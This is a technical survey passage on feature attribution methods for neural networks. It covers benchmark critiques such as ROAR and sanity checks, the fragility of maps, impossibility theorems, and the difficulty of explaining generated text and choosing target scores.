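The researchers then blurred finished attribution maps. Blurring doesn't use the network, so it can't add information about what the network relied on. It still improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a variant designed to stop the shape of the removed area from revealing the class. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, so part of these methods' lead may come from the shape of their maps. In the 2026 workshop version of their paper, Song and colleagues still see a use for ROAR but advise against ranking methods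 by it alone. They recommend reporting the smoothness of each method's maps alongside its score.

Another limitation of ROAR is that the retrained network may use different features from the original. In reviews where "delightful" always accompanies "superb", the earlier classifier checks only for "superb". If we delete "superb" everywhere and retrain, the new classifier can use "delightful" and lose no accuracy. "Superb" would then appear unimportant under ROAR, although it was the only word the original classifier used. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem with redundant features and recommend looking for a sudden drop in accuracy once the last of them is removed.

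### Suppressor variables

A model can also rely on a feature that has no relation to the label. Haufe and colleagues (2014) described this case in *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging*. Suppose one sensor records a signal s plus noise n, and another records only the noise:

x1 = s + n, x2 = n

The label is positive if s is above zero, and s and n are independent. The best model, F = x1 − x2 = s, subtracts the noise, so its weights are (1, −1). x2 is a suppressor variable, meaning that it carries no information about the label by itself but helps the model remove noise from x1, which does.

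With s = 1 and n = 2, the input is (3, 2) and F = 1. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline both assign 3 to x1 and −2 to x2. Someone reading this map might wrongly conclude that high values of x2 go with negative labels. In a brain study, they might locate activity at a sensor that picked up only noise.

The map is nevertheless faithful to the model, and the mistake is to read it as a description of the world. The model does use x2, and setting x2 to zero would raise F from 1 to 3. If s and n are normally distributed with equal variance, a model given only x1 would get the label right only 75% of the time.

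For the second kind of question, Haufe and colleagues propose replacing each weight with a measure of how the feature varies with the model's output. In this example, the measure is the feature's covariance with F divided by the variance of F, so x1 gets 1 and x2 gets 0. Conditional Shapley values, which account for dependence between features, only partly solve the problem. With the same normal distributions, they give 1.25 to x1 and −0.25 to x2.

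Suppressors also affect how we should read an experiment that Hooker and colleagues used to justify retraining. They generated data with 16 features that shared a source of noise, only four of which contained any signal. They removed the twelve without signal first, which they regarded as the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the deletion test made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held up until all twelve were gone.

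The best linear model for such data uses the twelve features to cancel the noise, so the fitted model did rely on them. The deletion test therefore gave the correct result for the model, although Hooker and colleagues count it as an error. ROAR correctly showed that four features are enough for this data, because they can cancel the noise among themselves.

### Randomising the model

If a map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when we destroy the learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into two tests:

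- The parameter randomisation test replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down to the input, and compares each new map with the original.
- The data randomisation test trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels. That network can only memorise the labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network that learned the real ones.

The researchers applied the tests to an ImageNet network and to smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced almost the same maps no matter how many layers were randomized, which agrees with the proof by Nie and colleagues that guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image.

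Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. Their maps of a bird still showed its outline after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when the researchers ignored the signs of the scores, but fell to about zero almost at once when they kept the signs.

Multiplying by the input explains why. Take an image of four pixels with the values (0, 0, 5, 4):

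| Network | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | (2, −1, 1, 2) | (0, 0, 5, 8) |
| Randomised | (−1, 3, 1, −2) | (0, 0, 5, −8) |

The gradients differ, but the products have the same size at every pixel and differ only in sign. Someone who looks only at the map's brightness could easily mistake a random network's map for a real explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing methods with an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a network or training data. Its output closely resembles some attribution maps. They also show that even the plain gradient highlights edges in a very simple network with one convolutional layer. In that network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active, and this pattern stays the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge.

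*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found that DeepLIFT and methods that leave the backward pass unmodified respond to random weights. Two other papers questioned how much the tests can establish. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of tasks confounded some of the results. A picture of one digit on a black background has little else for any map to highlight, so the maps may be similar because of the picture rather than the method.

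Binder and colleagues (2023) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. Units that were strongly active before are still likely to contribute strongly to the output, so a faithful map should keep some of its structure. They also found that noisy, uninformative maps do well in the test, because the maps from before and after randomisation have little similarity.

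The randomisation tests can therefore expose a method that ignores the network, but passing them doesn't make a map faithful. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed a lot after randomisation and takes this as a sign that they show what the model really sees, but the result shows only that the maps depend on the weights. A method can also fail these tests and perform very well on other measures, as guided backpropagation does according to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024).

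### Small changes to the input

Maps can also change too easily. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for invisible changes to a photograph that alter the map but not the predicted class. Writing I(x) for the map of input x, they searched for the change δ that makes

D(I(x), I(x + δ))

as large as possible, where D measures how much two maps differ. No pixel value could change by more than a small amount ε, and the predicted class had to stay the same. The search took up to 300 small steps. One version tried to lower the scores of the pixels that had ranked highest, one moved the centre of the highlighted area, and one drew the scores into a region chosen in advance.

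The researchers tested gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly, and on CIFAR-10. They drastically changed the maps from all three methods. If a doctor used such a map to decide where to take a biopsy, an attacker could change the biopsy site without changing the diagnosis.

A simple function shows how this can happen without any error in the method. Let F = 3 × max(x1, x2). At the input (1.01, 1), the gradient is (3, 0). At (1, 1.01), it is (0, 3). Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give (3.03, 0) and (0, 3.03). F is 3.03 at both points, but all the credit moves from x1 to x2. Both attributions describe the function correctly, because it switches from one feature to the other between the two points. Deep networks have many such switches. Ghorbani and colleagues caution that their results don't mean the attribution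 methods are broken.

If the network itself causes the instability, changing how it is trained should help. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) confirms that plain gradient maps are still very vulnerable, and finds that adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered inputs, makes them much more stable. This only helps people who can choose how to train the network, not those who have to explain an existing one.

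Retraining can also change which features get credit. If two features are strongly correlated, one training run may produce a network that relies mainly on x1, and the next an equally accurate network that relies mainly on x2. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a four-line proof, along with a computer-checked version, that no ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete. A faithful ranking has to put x1 first for one network and x2 first for the other, a stable ranking has to give the same order for both, and a complete ranking can't leave the two features tied. The proof doesn't rule out a faithful map of one particular network, but such a map may not hold after the next update.

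### Unknown spurious cues

A main reason to make attribution maps is to catch a model that uses a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection with it. In the wolf experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, LIME's maps helped students notice that a classifier relied on snow, but the snow was plainly visible in the pictures they were given.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the harder case, where nobody knows which cue to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. To confirm that a network had learned this cue, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes. They classed the network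 as spurious if its prediction switched to the class with the cue for more than 85% of these images. They classed a network as normal only if this rate stayed below 10% for every cue and class.

The researchers then compared the maps of spurious and normal networks, using gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation:

| Comparison | What it tests | Finding |
|---|---|---|
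| Spurious network, image with the cue, against a map of the cue alone | Does the map find a known cue? | Yes for tags and stripes, less so for blur |
| Spurious and normal networks, image without the cue | Would the map raise suspicion about an unknown cue? | Not conclusively |
| Spurious and normal networks, image with the cue | Does the map raise false alarms? | It can |

The result in the middle row is partly unavoidable, since a map can't highlight a tag that the image doesn't contain. The false alarms may occur because a tag has sharp edges, which some methods highlight whether or not the network uses them.

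They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate whether a dog classifier was ready for use. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw other kinds of explanation and some saw only the predictions. None of the explanations helped participants detect the problem if they had not been warned about spurious cues. Among those who had been warned, the researchers found evidence of a benefit only for a method that tests for concepts named by the user, and only when the cue was visible.

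*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown cues, and proposes a measure for comparing different types of explanation. However, a measurable difference between two networks' maps helps a developer only if the developer can see it, and developers usually don't have a clean network for comparison.

Attribution maps are therefore better for confirming that a model relies on a suspected cue than for discovering unknown cues. When users suspect a visible cue, Adebayo and colleagues advise making maps for inputs that contain it and explaining the score of the class it is thought to favour. Given the false alarms, it also makes sense to remove the cue and see whether the prediction changes.

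### What complete and linear methods can't reveal

Experiments can always leave open whether a better choice of settings would have helped. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which appeared in the journal PNAS in 2024, proved a limit that no setting can remove. It concerns people who use a score to predict what the model would do if a feature changed. Three models with a single feature x show the problem, for the input x = 1 and the baseline x = 0:

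| Model | F at baseline | F at input | Attribution | If x rises slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = max(1 − 2x, 2x − 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | F rises |
| F = min(2x, 2 − 2x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | F falls |
| F = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | F stays the same |

Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference between F's values at the two ends, which is zero for all three models, so the score can't distinguish them. Someone who answers "F rises" with 70% probability whenever the attribution is zero will give that answer equally often for each model.

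The theorem extends this to any number of features under these premises:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score depends only on its own function and its own baseline. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.
- The question concerns a neighbourhood of the feature's current value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside it.
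- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.
- The user knows only the scores, and nothing else that would narrow down the model.

Because of linearity, the proof can treat one feature at a time, as in the table. By completeness, that feature's score is the difference between the function's value at the input and its average value over the baseline. Changing the function outside the neighbourhood can produce any score without changing its behaviour inside, so every score is compatible with every local behaviour.

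Suppose a user wants to tell models with one behaviour from models with another. Let the sensitivity be the probability of recognising the first behaviour, and the specificity the probability of recognising the second, each for the model on which the user does worst. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss, with 0.5 for both, already reaches this limit.

The theorem rules out two common readings of such scores, unless the user has other knowledge about the model. A positive score doesn't guarantee that raising the feature will raise the output, so lenders can't reliably use it to advise a rejected loan applicant on what to change. The model may also depend on a feature that scores zero, so a zero score can't show that a model isn't using a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a published cancer-trial analysis that treated Shapley values near zero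 as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

The theorem doesn't apply to every use or every method. The scores still divide the difference between the model's outputs at the input and the baseline, as defined. For a linear model, they also correctly predict the effect of a change. Plain gradients are not complete, and the researchers prove that they can show whether the output is sensitive to a feature for small enough changes. For larger changes, gradients can fail too.

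The theorem concerns the worst case, so networks trained in practice might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They used each method's scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature, for changes of up to 10% of the feature's range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets but not all.

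On images, every method performed close to guessing. This result matters less in practice, because the experiment treated single pixels as features, and people usually want to know about whole regions.

Their alternative is to ask the model directly. To find out whether the output depends on a feature, change the feature at random n times and check whether the output ever moves by more than ε. If the changes go up to δ and the output can't change faster than L times the feature, this never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real dependence with a probability of at least

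1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs of the model are enough to give 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially when features have to change together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features. That is feasible for a small classifier and a handful of pixels, but the user has to decide beforehand which features to change and what change in the output would matter.

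## Why the methods need a single number to explain

An attribution map has many scores, but they all refer to one number, the target score. For a classifier, the obvious candidate is the logit of the class it chose. A language model's answer may be 200 tokens long, and no single number comes with it. Madsen and colleagues state in their survey that scoring input features can explain only one number, which for a language model means one class at one step of the output.

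### One output in each family

Suppose a network has m outputs, y1 to ym, and n inputs. The Jacobian is the table of all their derivatives, with one row per output and one column per input. A backward pass doesn't return this table. It starts with a weight u_k for each output and returns, for each input x_i,

Σ_k u_k × ∂y_k/∂x_i

These are the derivatives of one number, the weighted sum of the outputs. If one weight is 1 and the others are 0, the pass returns one row of the Jacobian, which is the saliency map of that output. For a text classifier, that single pass is enough, as *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) explains. But setting all the weights to 1 adds the rows together instead of returning them all:

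| Backward pass from | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| y1 only | 1 | 2 |
| y2 only | 1 | −2 |
| y1 and y2 together | 2 | 0 |

Each output responds twice as strongly to x2 as to x1, yet the combined pass gives x2 a zero because its two effects cancel.

Relevance propagation also starts from a number. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020), which extends LRP to a translation transformer, describes the last layer as one real-valued prediction, whose value the method passes back. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017) wanted to explain hidden states, the vectors that a translation network computes while producing each word. They propagated relevance from every entry of a vector and added up the results for each word. By the conservation rule, the words' relevances add up to the sum of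 the vector's entries, so that sum was in effect their target score. For the vector (3, −3), the score would be 0 even though both entries are nonzero.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy completeness, which means that the scores sum to F(x) − F(x'). The outputs must therefore be numbers, because we can't subtract one text answer, such as "I don't know", from another, such as "Paris". If a model has m numerical outputs, completeness can hold for each one separately, but then every feature has m scores.

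LIME and Kernel SHAP fit a linear function that predicts one response from a presence vector of fixed length. Explaining m responses therefore takes m fits, each of which produces its own map. The fits can share the same masked texts and model runs, so extra outputs add less computation here than they do for gradients.

All of these methods can therefore handle several outputs one at a time. The result is a table of scores, which takes computation to produce and time to read.

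### The cost of the table

Take a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 200. The first answer token has 1,000 tokens before it and the last has 1,199, so the number of token-to-token scores is

200 × 1,000 + (0 + 1 + ... + 199) = 200,000 + 19,900 = 219,900

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) arranges such scores in a table with one row per generated token. The columns for the prompt are full, while those for the answer form a triangle because a token can't influence the tokens before it.

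| Method | Runs needed to fill the table |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 200 backward passes |
| Integrated gradients with 50 points | 10,000 backward passes |
| Occlusion, one token at a time | 1,200 forward passes |

A transformer can compute the logits for all 200 answer positions in one forward pass over the finished text. Each position needs its own backward pass, because a combined pass would add the rows together. If each backward pass took a tenth of a second, gradient times input would need 20 seconds and integrated gradients almost 17 minutes. For occlusion, the number of runs depends instead on how many tokens are removed. It takes one run on the complete text, 1,000 runs that each remove a prompt token, and 199 that each remove an answer token other than the last. As long as the rest of the answer stays in place, every run with a token removed gives new probabilities for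 all the answer tokens after the gap.

The table covers only the tokens that the model chose, and it has one score per input token. The full Jacobian is far larger, with a row for every logit and a column for every entry in the input embeddings. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the model computes 10 million logits over the 200 steps, and each would need its own backward pass. If each embedding has 4,096 entries, the Jacobian has about 5 million columns, so computing it column by column instead would still take about 5 million passes.

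Ding and colleagues had the same problem on a smaller scale. Their method needs more computation as the number of hidden states to explain grows, and they suggested speeding it up with parallel hardware and stored intermediate results.

Explaining one answer token takes only one backward pass. Explaining the sum of all 200 log-probabilities also takes one, because the sum is a single number, but the result no longer shows which answer token depended on which part of the prompt. Even 10,000 passes are practical for someone investigating one important answer, but they would be a serious burden for a service that attached a map to every answer.

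### Answers with no common positions

Methods that alter the input have to compare the new output with the old one. This is easy with a classifier, because it computes a logit for "tabby cat" whatever the photograph shows. But suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If "black" is deleted, the model might write "Le chien est là", or stop after three words. The fourth word of the new translation, if there is one, doesn't measure how the deletion affected "noir". Comparing words by position is unreliable even when the meaning stays the same, because "No, thanks" and "Thanks, but no" have different words in every position.

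A linear fit needs responses that all measure the same quantity, so someone has to turn each answer into a number first. One way is to keep the original answer and measure the probability the model assigns to it after the change. Another, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used in 2017, is to check whether each word of the original answer still appears in the new one. Madsen and colleagues, discussing a different kind of explanation, mention a third way, which is to pass the output to a classifier of offensive text so that the combined system returns a class instead of text. All three are legitimate target scores, but a prompt word could matter a great deal for one and not at all for another.

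The comparison is simpler at a single step, before the model picks a token, because every version of the input yields one probability for each token in the vocabulary. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review, reports that Ma and colleagues (2018) scored source words by comparing these probabilities before and after setting a word to zero. But a word's relevance score is one number, so the method still has to reduce thousands of differences to one.

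### Choosing a token is a step

A toy model shows why we can't avoid comparing texts by differentiating through the whole generation process. The model takes a review whose only adjective has a positivity x between 0 and 1, and it outputs two tokens. For the first token, the logits are x for "Good" and 1 − x for "Bad", and the model picks the token with the larger logit. For the second token, the logit of an exclamation mark is 3 after "Good" and 0 after "Bad".

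| x | First token | Logit of "!" | Slope of that logit in x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Bad | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | Good | 3 | 0 |

The review determines everything here, but a small change to x almost never changes the first token, so the derivative is zero. At x = 0.5, where the first token changes, the derivative doesn't exist. Integrated gradients don't help. The logit rises by 3 from the baseline x = 0 to the input x = 0.8, but the slope is zero wherever it exists, so the adjective gets a score of 0 and completeness fails by 3.

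Many systems pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. For any one draw, the choice is still a step, since the model writes "Good" if a random number falls below the probability of "Good", but the average over many draws is smooth. At x = 0.8, the probability of "Good" is 0.65, so the average logit of the exclamation mark is 1.94, with a slope of about 1.37 in x. This slope is informative, but it describes what the model would write on average, and the user usually wants an explanation of the text the model did write. A real model also has far too many possible answers to average over exactly, so any such slope would be an estimate from samples.

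Jumps of this kind also occur inside mixture-of-experts models, where completeness can fail. A router sends each token to a few of the sub-networks, the experts, and this selection is a step too. Nguyen ran integrated gradients on one such model, OLMoE-1B-7B, for 60 questions and measured the completeness gap, the part of the change in the logit that the scores failed to account for:

| Points on the path | 50 | 200 |
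|---|---|---|
| Median gap, router selects again at each point | 121% | 47% |
| Median gap, selection fixed | 37% | 17% |

In the second row, the router kept the experts it had selected for the real input. With free selection, using more points didn't reliably reduce the gap, which was 56% with 20 points and rose before it fell. Two other mixture-of-experts models behaved similarly in smaller trials. On a linear model, where the correct scores are known, Nguyen's software reproduced them almost exactly, so a programming error is unlikely to be the cause. Fixing the selection removed most of the gap but not all of it, and the scores then explain a network that can't switch experts instead of the original network.

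Attribution methods for text usually deal with token choice by taking the tokens already written as given and explaining the next token's logit or log-probability. This makes the gradient calculation possible, because these values change smoothly with the embeddings and the choice of token does not, but it also treats the model's own earlier output as input.

### Generated tokens as output and input

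With "Good" fixed, a map of the toy model's second step gives all the credit for the exclamation mark to "Good" and none to the review. This correctly describes the second step, but it would be wrong to conclude that the review had no effect on the exclamation mark, because a more negative review would have led to "Bad" with no exclamation mark. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy.

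A more realistic case is a summary containing a fact that isn't in the source document. A developer makes a map for the false token and finds most of the weight on the words just before it, which the model wrote itself. Something in the document may have led the model to write those words, so the map doesn't show that the document played no part or that the fault lies in how the model continues its own text.

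Nguyen measured how much of a map the model's own words can take up. For 120 factual questions, OLMoE wrote answers of up to 16 tokens, and Nguyen scored all the preceding tokens at each step with integrated gradients. On average, the total size of the scores, ignoring their signs, divided up as follows:

| Part of the input | Share |
|---|---|
| Tokens that mark the chat format | 36% |
| The model's own earlier tokens | 29% |
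| The question | 25% |
| The system prompt (general instructions) | 10% |

Much of the format tokens' share comes from the marker at the start of the text, which attracts attention in many language models but carries no content. The model's own words received a larger share than the question, even though the answers were very short. The exact shares apply to one method, one model and short factual answers.

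Nguyen then kept the generated tokens fixed along the path, so that only the prompt tokens could receive scores. Their ranking changed considerably. Its rank correlation with the earlier ranking was 0.63, and only about half of the top five tokens stayed the same. Deleting the generated tokens from a finished map would therefore not have given the same result.

Leaving the words already written out of the scoring doesn't recover the influence that passed through them either. In the toy model, the review gets zero for the exclamation mark whether or not "Good" can receive a score, because "Good" stays in place. Nguyen notes that such scores add up only to what the prompt contributes given the words already written. The prompt's full influence also includes its effect on those words, and Walker and Ewetz criticise existing methods for discarding that effect.

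### Each step as a classification

Each step of text generation is a classification over the vocabulary, so one could object that generation requires nothing new. Walker and Ewetz accept the premise and conclude that any attribution method for classifiers can explain a single generated token. When Li and colleagues defined saliency for language in 2015, they already listed the next word among the labels that their formula could explain.

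They applied it to a network they had trained to reproduce its input, using 4 million English sentences averaging 22.5 words. At each output step, they computed derivatives with respect to every preceding word. When the network was about to output "hate", the region around "hate" in the input had a strong influence, so the network had learned which input words corresponded to which output words. This influence faded as the output grew.

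Ding and colleagues did something similar with LRP for a network that translated Chinese into English, and used the maps to study its mistakes. One translation began "in the history of the history of the history". For one occurrence of "history", the relevant words included two Chinese words from the source sentence and the "the" that the network had just written. The researchers concluded that the repetition came partly from the English context, not only from attention to the wrong Chinese words.

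These case studies didn't test whether the relevances were faithful, but they do show that classifier methods run on generated text without any change in principle. They also show that someone still has to choose what to explain, which the objection leaves out. In another case, the network was meant to translate "votes of confidence in senate and house" but left out "house". A missing word has no logit to explain until someone decides at which step it should have appeared. Ding and colleagues chose to explain the token that ends the sentence, because it had come too early. That was a sensible choice, but someone else could have chosen a different target for the map, such as the low score for "house" after "senate".

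Another mistake reversed the meaning of a sentence. The Chinese original means that there can be no talk of development until people can subsist, but the network translated it as "we will talk about development". The Chinese word for "not" had the highest relevance when the network wrote "about", yet the translation contained no negation. The researchers suggested that the words "will talk" had determined what came next. The reader wants to know why the network left out "not", but the map only explains why it chose "about".

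Walker and Ewetz find stepwise maps inadequate for a different reason. They want to trace the influence on any part of the answer back to the prompt, through the tokens in between. This matters most when a model works through a problem in writing before it gives the result. Suppose the last line of a calculation is "so the total is 12". A map for "12" may point to the line above, where the model wrote "7 + 5 = 12". Even if the map for every step is correct, the reader still doesn't know which figures in the question led to the 7 and the 5.

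### Why researchers began with classifiers

*A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2017) was among the first papers to describe the restriction as a problem. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola observed that most earlier work handled only predictions that were a number or a category. LIME, the method closest to theirs, also assumes that the input has a fixed-size representation. Sentences, graphs and other structured outputs vary in size and complexity. Explaining them therefore requires deciding which parts of the output to explain, as well as how to explain them.

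They also argued that an explanation should get larger as the input and output do, and that it should consist of pieces small enough to understand. Explaining a class label takes only one such piece. For a translated sentence, they looked for several groups of input and output words that depended on each other. Altering the input is also harder, because removing random words may not leave a sentence. They therefore used a generative model to generate variations of the input sentence.

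Four years later, Madsen and colleagues found that most methods were still made mainly for models that return a class, and that the few that could handle text output often weren't designed for it. They suspected, but didn't test, that part of the reason was that explanations of text output may depend more on interactive graphics, which are harder to build and harder to write about in the usual machine learning venues.

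The sizes of the tables make this guess plausible. Li and colleagues could print theirs as a grid because a sentence of about 22 words and its copy fit easily on a page. At one millimetre per token, the table for the 1,000-token prompt would be 1.2 metres wide. Li and colleagues and Ding and colleagues both published static pictures of sequence models, and their papers appeared at conferences on language processing rather than general machine learning. This fits the guess but hardly confirms it. Publishing habits could explain why few researchers worked on text output, but not why the methods themselves need a single number.

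### Mathematics, cost and the unstated question

Mathematically, the methods need only a numerical output, because they rely on derivatives, completeness or linear fits. Choosing a token is a discrete step, so it can't be differentiated in the ordinary way. But once someone fixes the text and chooses a number to explain, such as the log-probability of one of its tokens, the existing methods work unchanged. If there are several numbers, each can in principle have its own map.

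People are reluctant to make all those maps because of the computing time required. For gradient methods, that time grows in proportion to the number of answer tokens, so it is a practical limit that faster hardware or shorter answers can ease.

More computing can't settle what the map should explain. "Why this answer?" could mean why the model wrote "noir" and not another colour, why it mentioned a colour at all, or which sentence of the prompt shaped the whole reply. The question also leaves open whether the model's own earlier words may count as reasons. Classifiers required a choice too, since a user could request the map of a class that the model had rejected, but software could use the predicted class by default, which most users would have wanted anyway. A generated text has no default target that suits most questions, so the user has to choose one before any method can run.

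## Choosing the number to explain, from class scores to next-token scores

A user who wants to explain one token, such as "noir" in a translation, must still choose whether the target score is the token's logit, its probability or the logarithm of that probability. Attribution methods measure how a score responds to the input, and these three respond differently, even though they rank the vocabulary's tokens in the same order for any given input.

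### Logit, log-probability and probability

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

log P_c = S_c − log Σ_k exp(S_k)

where S_c is the logit of the chosen token and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The derivative of the logarithm of a sum is the derivative of the sum divided by the sum. For the last term, this is Σ_k exp(S_k) × ∂S_k/∂x_i divided by Σ_k exp(S_k). Each exp(S_k) divided by the total is just the probability P_k, so

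∂log P_c/∂x_i = ∂S_c/∂x_i − Σ_k P_k × ∂S_k/∂x_i

The gradient of the log-probability is the gradient of the chosen logit minus the probability-weighted average of the gradients of all the logits. The gradient of the probability P_c is that difference multiplied by P_c.

Take a vocabulary of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and explain the first token. Three input features affect the logits as follows:

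| Feature | Gradients of the three logits | Score from the logit | Score from the log-probability | Score from the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.4, 1, 0 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.05 |

Feature A has the highest score for the logit, even though it has no effect on the next-token probabilities. It raises every logit by the same amount, and the softmax cancels that shift. Feature B has the highest score for the log-probability, and raising it by 0.1 lifts the token's probability from 0.5 to about 0.515. Feature C has a positive score for the logit but a negative score for the log-probability, because it raises a rival token's logit more than the token's own and so makes the token less likely.

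The logit suited Simonyan and colleagues, who wanted to generate an image of a typical member of a class. But which token a language model picks depends on how the logits of all the tokens compare, and the logit of one token doesn't capture that comparison.

The log-probability works less well when the model is confident. Its gradient equals (1 − P_c) times the difference between the chosen logit's gradient and the average gradient of the other logits. At a probability of 0.99, the first factor is 0.01, so every score is small. This factor is the same for every feature, so it doesn't change their ranking, but small errors can obscure the real differences between features.

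### Probability and log-probability along a path

At a single input, the gradient of the probability P_c equals P_c times the gradient of the log-probability, and P_c is the same for every feature. Plain gradients and gradient times input therefore rank features identically for the probability and the log-probability. Integrated gradients may rank them differently, because P_c changes along the path from the baseline to the input.

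Suppose a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.1 in the first half of the path, entirely because of feature A, and from 0.1 to 0.9 in the second half, entirely because of feature B. If the target score is the log-probability, A gets log(100), or about 4.6, and B gets log(9), or about 2.2. If the target score is the probability, A gets 0.099 and B gets 0.8. A makes the token a hundred times more likely, but B adds most of the probability. The two maps rank the features in opposite orders, even though both satisfy completeness.

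Nguyen measured how much this choice matters in practice, using integrated gradients on the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE. The experiment kept the questions, the answers and the method the same and changed only the target score. These are the average agreements between the resulting rankings of the prompt tokens over 120 questions:

| Target scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
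|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 60% |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 54% |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 43% |

The lowest agreement is between the two scores that plain gradients don't distinguish, so the disagreement must come from the path. Some of it may be numerical error, since integrated gradients are imprecise on this model when its router selects new experts along the path. A rank correlation also counts unimportant tokens, whose order may be close to arbitrary. Still, if about half of the top five tokens change, a reader who looks only at the highlighted words would see a different explanation.

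### What a logit means on its own

Feature A in the first example illustrates a general problem with logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, considered adding the same function g(x) to every logit of a classifier. The probabilities don't change for any input, because the softmax cancels the common term. But the gradient of every logit changes by the gradient of g, and g can be any function.

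With g = −x_A, for example, feature A's score falls from 1 to 0. With g = −x_A + 5x_C, feature C becomes by far the most important. The three classifiers give the same probabilities for every input, and therefore the same log-probability gradients, but their logit maps highlight different features.

The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't determine the common term, even in real networks where nobody has added such a function. The term is a by-product of the network's architecture and training run. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that a single logit and its gradient are meaningless on their own, and advise practitioners to avoid maps based on them.

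Logit maps of ordinary image classifiers still often highlight the object. One hypothesis is that this may happen because the logits also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like. S_c(x) can then be read as the logarithm of how common the image x is among images of class c, plus a constant, and its gradient shows which changes would make the image more typical of class c.

To test the hypothesis, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with extra loss terms that made this hidden image model better or worse. They then replaced the pixels that each network's map rated least relevant and measured how well accuracy held up. Accuracy held up better with maps from networks that had a better image model. These maps were even better than the standard network's own gradients at finding pixels that the standard network could do without. A different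 network's map can hardly be a direct record of what the standard network computed, so this result supports the view that logit gradients reflect the data as well as the decision.

The log-probability can also be manipulated. Adding a wave such as 0.001 × sin(10,000x) changes the score by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by up to 10. The training loss is the negative log-probability of the correct class, and Srinivas and Fleuret therefore call its gradients unreliable too. They add that these gradients are close to zero for confident predictions, so noise from training can easily dominate them. Both problems come from using the slope at one point, and they affect the logit as well. The log-probability does avoid the separate problem of the common term.

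### Why this token and not that one

Subtracting one logit from another also removes the common term. The difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

S_t − S_f = log(P_t / P_f)

Here t is the target token and f is the foil, a token the model could have produced instead. A map of this difference is a contrastive explanation of why the model chose t rather than f. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) introduced the approach for text classifiers, to identify which label a feature was useful for and against which alternative.

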